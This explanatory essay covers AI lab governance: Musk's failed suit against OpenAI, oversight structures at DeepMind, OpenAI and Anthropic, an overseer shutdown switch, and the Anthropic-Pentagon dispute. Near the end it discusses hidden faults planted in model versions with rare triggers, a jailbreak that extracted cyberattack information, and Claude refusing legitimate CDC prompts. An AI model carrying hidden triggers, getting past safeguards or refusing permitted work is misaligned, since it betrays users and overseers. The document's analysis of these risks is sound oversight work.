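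Musk announced the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and the dismissal stands unless that court reverses it. The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit for suing began to run is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Appeals courts normally accept a trial judge's factual findings unless they are clearly wrong.

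The advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, according to a jury researcher quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), so Musk has to challenge the judge's own decision. If he succeeds, he will still need a ruling that there was a trust and that OpenAI breached it.

### Do private suits come too late?

When a lab changes gradually, it is hard for a founder to time a lawsuit. In 2019 OpenAI could say that its nonprofit still controlled the new company and that investors' returns were capped. A donor who sued then might have lost because little had gone wrong yet. By the time the change was obvious, investors had put in billions of dollars and employees owned valuable shares, so any judge had good reason to hesitate before undoing it.

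The courts were also slow once Musk sued. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring in advance. She called it a "toss-up" whether a trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, though Fortune (2025) reported that she seemed inclined to stop the restructuring if a trust did exist. She offered a fast trial that autumn, but the trial didn't begin until the following April, six months after OpenAI had completed the restructuring.

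But Musk could have sued much earlier. His federal case took about 21 months from filing to verdict. At that pace, a suit filed when OpenAI announced its for-profit company in March 2019 would have produced a verdict by the end of 2020. Undoing the change would have been far easier then, because Microsoft had invested $1 billion, compared with more than $13 billion later, and ChatGPT did not exist.

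### Did Musk know and wait?

Few donors are as well placed to sue as Musk was. He was rich, he had helped to write the mission, and Altman sent him the plans for the for-profit company before announcing it. Zilis, his employee, was close to OpenAI's leaders. According to Washington Post reporter Gerrit De Vynck, in a PBS interview by Bennett and Holmes, Musk testified that he was busy and had read only the first page of certain documents. That is a weak excuse when the question is what he should have discovered. He also founded xAI in 2023, the year before he sued, so he had a commercial reason to want OpenAI weakened.

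Musk's best answer is that Altman told him only part of the story. Altman wrote in March 2019 that investors understood they "should never expect a profit", but Judge Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that he told Musk how high the limit on profits was, or that nearly all of the nonprofit's intellectual property had moved to the for-profit arm. Musk could therefore have known that the for-profit arm existed without knowing how much it held.

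Even so, in September 2020 Musk wrote that licensing the GPT-3 model exclusively to Microsoft seemed "the opposite of open". Openness was one of the two conditions he says he attached to his gifts, so he had good reason to investigate nearly a year before the August 2021 cut-off. The jury's finding looks right on this evidence.

### Should the attorneys general decide?

OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit humanity, and an official who represents the public is a more natural defender of that purpose than a donor who runs a competitor. Musk asked for the damages to go to the nonprofit, but his company xAI would have gained if a court had removed OpenAI's leaders. An attorney general also doesn't need to prove that a gift came with conditions, because he can enforce the charity's stated purpose. A suit by an attorney general would therefore have avoided the arguments about donor-advised funds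 and about what Musk meant in 2015.

California's attorney general refused to let Musk sue in the state's name and declined to join his case. Instead, he and Delaware's attorney general negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year and attached conditions to the 2025 restructuring before it took effect. Musk's case went to trial after the restructuring.

Officials may have too little time or political support to enforce a lab's original purpose, and if only they can sue, the public has nobody else to turn to. This concern was part of California's reason for letting other plaintiffs sue in 1964. Letting donors sue as a backup seems sensible if they act promptly. A time limit helps by stopping them from holding a claim until they can use it for commercial advantage.

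A founder can improve his position by signing a gift agreement before he gives anything. The agreement can state the conditions of the gift, require the laboratory to tell him before it transfers important assets, and redirect the money to another charity if the laboratory breaks the terms. The foundation in the 2005 case was able to sue because it had a clause redirecting the money. The founder would probably have to give directly rather than through a donor-advised fund.

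A founder who got the money back would still not get the model. By 2026, $38 million was trivial to OpenAI, while the weights were the basis of a company valued at $852 billion. A founder who cares about the technology would do better to make the gift conditional on the nonprofit owning the weights, and to require an outside party's consent before anyone can transfer or exclusively license them.

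## Can an oversight body be built that still works in a dispute?

Requiring an outside party's consent protects a model only if that party can find out what the laboratory is doing and get someone to carry out its decisions. OpenAI's old board struggled with both when it dismissed Sam Altman. DeepMind's founders, two state attorneys general and Anthropic's founders have each tried to set up stronger oversight. Their designs differ in who appoints the overseers, what they can order, what staff, information and technical access they have, and who can change or abolish their powers.

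### DeepMind's missing board

Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014. Facebook had offered more money, and Elon Musk had also tried to buy the company, so Google had good reason to accept unusual terms. The founders asked for an ethics and safety board, and Google agreed. In 2019, the journalist Hal Hodson reported in the magazine 1843 that the two sides had also signed an agreement giving such a board control over any AGI that DeepMind built.

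The board held its first meeting in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, both attended. By the end of that year both men were backing OpenAI, a new competitor, and Hassabis felt they had taken advantage of what they heard. The board never became a working overseer. People who know enough about AI to judge a laboratory's work, and are prominent enough to stand up to Google, often have plans of their own.

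DeepMind's founders then proposed a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent Alphabet, and three independents. Either side would have needed two of the independents to reach a majority of five, so whoever chose the independents could have decided many disputes in advance. Even with neutral independents, Alphabet would have been paying for a laboratory whose board could overrule it, and Google refused the proposal in 2017.

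Talks about other arrangements went on for four more years. DeepMind's managers suggested a partial spin-out or a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Most of its members worked for the company whose decisions they might have to oppose, and Google could presumably replace them or dissolve the board.

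The founders' main leverage after the sale was that they could leave and take many researchers with them. But they would have left behind the code, models and computers, all of which Google owned, and they had no offer like the one Microsoft later made to OpenAI's staff. DeepMind also depended on its parent's money. Its 2019 accounts show a £477 million loss and a £1.1 billion debt to the Google group, which the group wrote off. The founders also lacked a veto like Microsoft's at OpenAI, so they couldn't block anything Google wanted to do, and Google could wait. Suleyman, who had pushed hardest for outside oversight, left for a policy job at Google in December 2019.

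On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped being DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, would run it as a senior vice president and report to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for DeepMind. Three DeepMind engineers saw this as a loss of independence, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). A Google spokesperson disputed that and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

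Both accounts may be accurate for now, but Pichai can withdraw any autonomy he grants. The chairman of an independent company usually leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive. Hassabis chairs a unit whose manager answers to Pichai, so his title gives him no such power.

An independent board might have reviewed DeepMind's military work. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Nolan reported that a group in London began trying to form a union in May and that Google has declined to recognise it voluntarily. A recognised union could bargain with Google and organise a strike, but it would have no vote on what the company does with a model.

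### How the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed the restructuring that Musk later failed to undo in court. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly fewer than Microsoft. It also received a warrant for more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

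The Foundation has a quarter of OpenAI Group's shares, so other shareholders would outvote it on many ordinary matters. It has control because, according to OpenAI's website, it has special rights to appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors and replace them at any time. No investor can outvote the Foundation on these decisions by buying more shares.

As before, the Foundation's directors choose their own successors. OpenAI's announcement listed eight directors, and seven, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The Foundation could replace OpenAI Group's directors, but seven of the eight people making that decision would be members of the board they were judging. This overlap makes a quarrel between the two boards unlikely, but it also means hardly anyone on the Foundation's board sees the company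 from outside.

### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. Because the attorneys general of both states could have challenged the restructuring in court, they had more leverage than DeepMind's founders ever had after 2014. Kathy Jennings of Delaware set out her conditions in a public statement of no objection:

- On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
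- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair, initially Kolter, may not be a director of OpenAI Group. He may attend all its board meetings and must receive all the safety information that its directors get.
- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including that chair, who do not sit on OpenAI Group's board.
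- The Foundation gets access to OpenAI Group's models, research and employees.
- The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that includes provisions on safety. He announced that the company had promised to stay in California.

On safety, these duties are stricter than the usual ones at a public benefit corporation. A director of OpenAI Group can't lawfully vote to keep a dangerous model running for the money it earns, but can still argue that the model isn't dangerous or that the question is mainly commercial. If OpenAI wanted to cut a month of testing to launch before a competitor, for example, the directors might disagree about whether that was a safety decision.

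Kolter's right to information addresses only part of the old board's problem. He sees what OpenAI Group's directors see, so if executives mislead the directors, as Tasha McCauley believed Altman had misled her, they mislead Kolter too. The Foundation's access to models and employees may be more useful, because the committee could question engineers directly or have an outside laboratory repeat a test. But the committee's members have other jobs, and Jennings's statement does not require OpenAI to give them their own technical staff.

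The committee had four members in late 2025. That November, Kolter told the Associated Press that they could ask OpenAI to delay a release until it had taken certain precautions. He would not say whether they had ever done so. Confidentiality may help the committee get frank answers from the company, but outsiders can't tell whether the committee has ever stopped anything.

Investors would probably find it hard to take away the Foundation's special rights. Under Delaware law, a company's board normally has to propose a charter change before shareholders can vote on it, and the holders of a class of shares get a separate vote if the change would harm that class's special rights. The Foundation appoints the board and holds the rights. It is more likely to lose them by agreeing to give them up, as OpenAI's nonprofit did with most of its intellectual property in 2019. The most useful condition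 for preventing that is advance notice to the attorney general, which gives her time to go to court, though not a veto.

### Anthropic's Trust and its founders' share

Anthropic divides power between a trust and its founders. The company, which began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, describes five classes of shares in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public:

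| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | Ordinary matters, with one vote a share and at most 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
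| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | Ordinary matters, including the other directors, with 50.1 per cent of the vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, elect their own successors, and are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. In late October 2026 one seat was empty. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chaired the Trust, and the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

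Anthropic's trustees have no authority over the company's daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They choose directors, and the board supervises the executives. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, but the Trust would normally have to do so through the four directors it appoints to the seven-member board.

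The Trust does have some rights to information. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the company's certificate of incorporation requires Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Under the October 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic also had to show the board and the Trust its decision to deploy some powerful models, and the reports behind it, before going ahead. But neither right gives trustees a login to Anthropic's systems, or engineers who could check what the company reports.

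The founders' Class F share gives them far more votes than their ownership stake would. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a fund for public benefit. These figures imply that the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holding, which would leave the group with about 2 per cent of the company and still 50.1 per cent of the vote.

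### How these powers can lapse

The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in the company that holds it for 90 days in a row. Public shareholders would then elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose.

A falling-out among the founders could weaken the share long before that. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. With all seven still there, four founders can cast the whole 50.1 per cent against the wishes of the other three. But if three want one director, three want another and one abstains, public investors decide the election. This rule prevents a deadlock and gives the founders a reason to settle their quarrels privately.

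The Trust's share has no expiry date, but the Trust's founding terms let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust, including its powers, without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls these provisions "failsafe". The company explained that the Trust was an experiment that might need correcting, and that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Critics asked how large the majority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that without this figure, nobody outside Anthropic could know whether the Trust could do anything the shareholders disliked.

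An older version of the company's charter answered part of this criticism. In *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a reader of that version concluded that the Trust's shares would last until the Trust agreed to convert them, and that Anthropic could not take away the Trust's powers in the meantime. The company also had to give the Trust five days to intervene before anyone transferred shares with half or more of the votes. From the charter as it stood in early October 2026, loops reached a similar conclusion and inferred that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was not public at that point, and neither was a separate voting agreement that might bind the Trust's choice of directors.

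The public offering added another way to overrule the Trust. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can do so if they vote together. That fits the limited role of the employees' shares. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, and Popular AI says they vote on specified protections. The founders therefore need their employees' votes, but no one else's, to abolish the Trust's powers.

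### Is the Trust strong enough?

Anthropic justifies the Trust by pointing to a weakness in public benefit corporations. The law allows their directors to put the public ahead of profit, but shareholders usually elect those directors and rarely choose people who will reduce the value of their shares. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who helped design the Trust, presents it as a way to give the job of choosing directors to people with expertise and no financial stake. This matters more in an AI company than in most, because a serious accident could harm millions of people who own no shares in it.

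The trustees can also replace one director and wait, which is less drastic than dismissing a chief executive. The founders' vote makes a hostile takeover nearly impossible, because a buyer with every Class A share would still have only 49.9 per cent of the general vote and no say over the Trust's directors.

There is also a good argument for giving employees a formal vote on a few important questions. Having a vote might persuade them to use it before they threaten to leave. If they refuse to help the founders weaken the Trust, the founders will also find it much harder to claim that the whole company supports them.

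Critics say the trustees are poorly suited to their purpose. Mowshowitz writes that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. None of the four trustees in October was known mainly for work on AI safety. They may be well qualified to choose directors, but if engineers disagree about whether a model is dangerous, the trustees will have to rely on others' judgment. DeepMind's first board had the opposite weakness, because some of its members knew the field well enough to help start a competitor.

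The Trust has also been slow to use its power to appoint directors. Its four seats on the board were all full for only a few weeks in spring 2026. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, on 14 April, and another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. By 7 October nobody had replaced him, loops noted, so the Trust had three directors on a board of six. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the casting vote in a tie, so the Trust had lost its majority and its directors would be outvoted if the other three opposed them.

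Enforcement is another weakness. The Trust's lawyers explained in 2023 that the company, and groups of shareholders who had held enough shares for long enough, could enforce the trust agreement. These are the parties most likely to gain from a weak Trust. By contrast, a state attorney general can step in at OpenAI's Foundation.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. Formally, the Trust can, through its directors, but no public dispute has yet tested whether it would or whether the company would obey.

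### An order to withdraw a model

Suppose a widely used model turns out to be much better at helping people design dangerous viruses than its tests suggested. The overseers want it withdrawn today, but the chief executive thinks they are overreacting and refuses.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out | Committee chair's right to safety information; Foundation's access to models and staff | Reports to the board, where the Trust's directors sit | Whether staff can report a danger without going through management |
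| Give the order | Vote of the Safety and Security Committee | Vote of the whole board | Whether OpenAI's committee has ever halted a release |
| Remove the chief executive | Vote of OpenAI Group's board; if it refuses, the Foundation can replace its members | Vote of the board; if the Trust's directors refuse, the Trust can replace them | The Trust's voting agreement, as of early October 2026 |
| Switch the model off | An administrator's login, and Microsoft's cooperation for its own copy | An administrator's login, and the cooperation of cloud companies that offer the model | Who holds the logins, and whose orders they would follow |
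| Enforce the decision | Delaware's courts, at the request of the Foundation or an attorney general | Delaware's courts, at the request of the company or a director | The safety conditions in Microsoft's licence; the Trust agreement, as of early October 2026 |

At OpenAI, the two sides would first argue over the committee's authority. Delaware's conditions mention halting a release, and this model is already out, so the chief executive's lawyers could say that the committee can stop the next model but can't withdraw this one. The committee would answer that it can require "mitigation measures", of which halting a release is only the most drastic example. The committee seems to have the better argument, since many dangers appear only after people start using a model. But the chief executive only needs an argument plausible enough to keep the model running while lawyers review the dispute.

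If the chief executive still refuses, the committee can't dismiss him on its own. In October 2025, three of its four members sat on OpenAI Group's seven-member board and all four sat on the Foundation's eight-member board, so they would have needed one more vote on each. The other directors could not lawfully cite lost revenue as a reason to side with him, but they could say that they trusted his judgment of the risk. With limited technical help of their own, the committee's members might struggle to prove him wrong.

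Anthropic's trustees would have to ask their directors to propose the withdrawal to the board, because they could not order it themselves. If all four of those directors voted in favour, the proposal would pass even if the other three opposed it. With one of the four seats empty, as in early October, the vote could be tied at three to three. The certificate then in force would have let the chief executive break the tie and keep his model running.

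The casting vote would not help him in a board vote on his dismissal, because it does not apply where he has a conflict of interest. But a three-to-three tie is not a majority, so the Trust's directors could still fail to remove him unless he or one of his allies abstained. The trustees' best move would be to fill the empty seat. They could do this without anyone else's permission, and probably within a day if they had a candidate ready. They could also remove a director of their own who sided with management.

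The founders' 50.1 per cent does not count in any of these votes. Their best response would be to ask employees to help them overrule the Trust, and the speed of this step is the hardest to predict. If they needed to change the company's charter, the board would normally have to propose the change first, and the Trust's directors could refuse. If shareholders can instead act through the failsafe in the trust agreement, the founders might not need the board. As a listed company, Anthropic would have to announce its chief executive's departure within four business days, so the dispute would soon be public.

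Even if the board won completely, the model would keep running until someone removed it from the servers. An interim chief executive would have to find an engineer who could do this and who believed the new instructions were valid. Withdrawing a model requires only a few administrators to act once, whereas OpenAI's directors in 2023 needed a whole staff to keep working for them. But if the dismissed chief executive is popular, the few administrators with access may be people he hired, and they could refuse.

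Copies of a model held by other companies are another obstacle. OpenAI can ask Microsoft to stop offering the model in Microsoft's products, but the published terms don't show when Microsoft would have to agree. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Amazon and Google own non-voting shares in Anthropic, so the Trust's directors and the public can't count on company law to secure their help and would have to rely on contracts.

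A Delaware court could decide who was in charge, but probably not for two or three months unless it imposed a temporary arrangement. At OpenAI, an attorney general who agreed with the committee could back its request with the state's authority. Until a judge acted, the model would follow the instructions of whoever had the login.

### A switch for the overseers

Both companies could close much of this gap by giving a named officer the power to take a model offline on the overseers' instructions. Management could not dismiss that officer without the overseers' consent. The officer could stop models from answering users but could not copy the weights, change them or start a new version, and so could not steal the technology or run the company. The contract with each cloud provider could require it to follow the same instructions.

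Under this arrangement, an attacker who stole the login could interrupt a service that hospitals and companies depend on, and overseers with poor information could shut down a safe model. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, by Mowshowitz's figures, so a mistaken shutdown of everything it sells would cost it about $180 million a day. Requiring two officers with separate keys would reduce the risk of theft, and ending the shutdown after a week unless the board renews it would limit the damage from a mistake.

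The overseers would also have to use the login occasionally. DeepMind's safety board faded after one meeting and Anthropic's Trust left a seat empty for months, so a power reserved for emergencies may not work when one comes. Once a year, the officer could take a little-used model offline for an hour on the overseers' instruction alone. If the login has expired, or the engineers on duty call the chief executive for permission, the company can fix the problem before a dispute.

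## Who controls a model running on a customer's machines?

The officer in that arrangement could take a model offline only where the company or a cooperating cloud provider runs it. Most people use Claude that way, but Anthropic has also supplied copies to the US military that it says it cannot access, change or switch off. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought in two courts over how much control Anthropic still had over those copies.

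### Hosted and delivered models

A hosted model runs on machines that its developer owns or rents, and customers send requests to it. A delivered model is a fixed copy that the developer hands over to run in the customer's own environment, such as a company data centre or a classified government network.

| | Hosted by the developer | Delivered to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the requests | The developer, within the limits of its privacy promises | Whoever runs the customer's environment |
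| Who can install a new version | The developer, at any time | The customer, once the developer supplies one |
| Who can block a use | The developer, with filters or by closing an account | The customer; the developer only through earlier training or a lawsuit |
| Who can switch it off | The developer | The customer, or its cloud provider |

Suppose Halyard had sold one insurer a copy of its claims model to run in the insurer's data centre. If Omar shut down Halyard's Amazon account, every other customer would lose the service, but this insurer's copy would keep running. Ruth couldn't shut that copy down either if the insurer stopped paying, and would have to sue.

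Unlike weights released to the public, a delivered copy stays with a known customer who has signed a contract. A cloud provider often runs the copy for the customer, which lets the provider shut it off. A developer can try to keep that ability too by packaging the model in software that stops working unless it regularly contacts the developer. This method can't be used on a classified network with no internet connection.

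The developer keeps one kind of influence, through the model's training. A copy trained to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them until someone retrains or replaces it.

### What Anthropic supplied

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that it gets through Anthropic's partner companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three kinds of protection on Claude and how they differ for the military:

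- Anthropic trains its models to follow human values and intentions, which affects their behaviour wherever they run.
- On the commercial version, safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor only records risk scores. It can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores.
- A usage policy lists what customers may not do. The Pentagon's version had fewer restrictions and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. It always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and strike it by itself.

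The policy was purely a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it on the Pentagon's systems and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model, so it would probably have learned of a breach from a contractor or the press.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI would make possible.

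The Pentagon objected that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, a military software contractor, about its technology's role in the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. But Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working.

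On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. He said that if the company refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to the military or as essential to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* replied that he had no legal authority to restrict contractors' other work, and the government later conceded this in court.

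Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 4 March, two days after writing that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat to national security, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### No login and no switch

In the memo behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". If he was right, Anthropic could have interrupted a military operation it disapproved of.

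Two Anthropic executives, including Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, said in sworn statements that the company's role in the deployment ends once it provides the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. They said Anthropic can't log in to the deployed copy, read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The copy doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, and the cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone can use it in operations.

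The government offered no evidence against this account and gradually stopped relying on the idea of a switch. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access to the deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

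The court record strongly supports Anthropic on the narrow question of whether it could switch the model off remotely. It also contains no evidence that the company ever tried to interfere with a military operation.

### Could the danger be in the next version?

The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic trains every future version of Claude and could build its own moral and political judgments, or a hidden fault, into a new model. The Pentagon might install that model without noticing, because it couldn't detect either one from the weights alone.

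Testing reduces this risk but can't remove it. If a hidden fault affects one request in a million, ten thousand test prompts drawn at random from ordinary use would have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. Testers can do better by imitating the operations they care about most, as the Pentagon does, but a supplier that wanted to hide a fault could choose an unlikely trigger.

But the same is true of every AI supplier, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The Pentagon could also refuse a new version and keep the one it had tested. This would protect it for a while, but its copy would fall behind newer models, much as the models Microsoft licensed from OpenAI would have if the two companies had separated.

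An openly trained refusal is easier to test for than sabotage, but it can still cause trouble. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov because the CDC was using the commercial version, but it shows how a restriction designed for the public can obstruct a government user with a legitimate reason to ask.

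### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts, as the company explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Judge Rita Lin heard the California challenge. She suspended the government's actions on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's order, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

Under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court comparing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

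| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Those acts, and to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Anthropic's lack of a remote switch | Undermined the main reason for the designation | Left its influence over new versions |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
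| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Lin gave the technical evidence a lot of weight. Once the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could reach the deployed models, she found nothing about Claude that made it riskier than any other opaque AI model. The only remaining issue specific to Anthropic was the government's distrust of the company, which she traced mainly to Anthropic's public statements. She ruled that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and a hearing. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

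In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits encoding restrictions into Claude to stop it from performing certain tasks. He added that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

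The majority found that these restrictions counted as manipulating a product to deny its function, even though Anthropic meant well. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as explaining that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." In response to Anthropic's point about a remote switch, the judges noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber".

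Judge Karen Henderson dissented, mainly over what the law means. She read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product does not manipulate it, so it didn't matter that Anthropic's training could influence future versions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

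The majority was right that training gives a developer influence over a copy it can no longer reach. A commander whose software refuses a lawful order has the same problem whether the developer was malicious or principled. But every major developer trains its models to refuse something, such as help with building biological weapons, so the majority's reading could cover all of them. The main safeguard is then the requirement that an exclusion be necessary and that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available.

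Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the Pentagon had such a measure because it could simply not buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government replied in the California case that this would not address Claude's use in products its contractors supply. That concern is reasonable, but the government could have told contractors to leave Claude out of particular systems. The majority allowed Hegseth to break with Anthropic completely instead of examining each contractor's use. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, calls the result troubling and says it leaves contractors with more uncertainty.

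The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of "supply chain risk", since the appeals court said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. They conflict on free speech, because Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism and the appeals court majority found that it had not.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured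 the executive. In the meantime the designation stands. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed about three weeks before the appeals court ruled.

### The June shutdown

While the Pentagon case was in court, another part of the government got Anthropic to switch off two hosted models in about a day. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, according to its launch announcement. The model was based on the more powerful Mythos 5 and had safeguards against misuse, such as cyberattacks.

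On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that his company's researchers had obtained restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5. They had used a jailbreak, a series of prompts that gets around a model's safeguards. By Friday evening, the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

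The order covered people outside the United States and non-citizens inside it, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans the order still allowed to use them, and said it had no other option. Online services usually have a customer's email address and payment card details but no record of their citizenship, and thousands of people may use a single company account.

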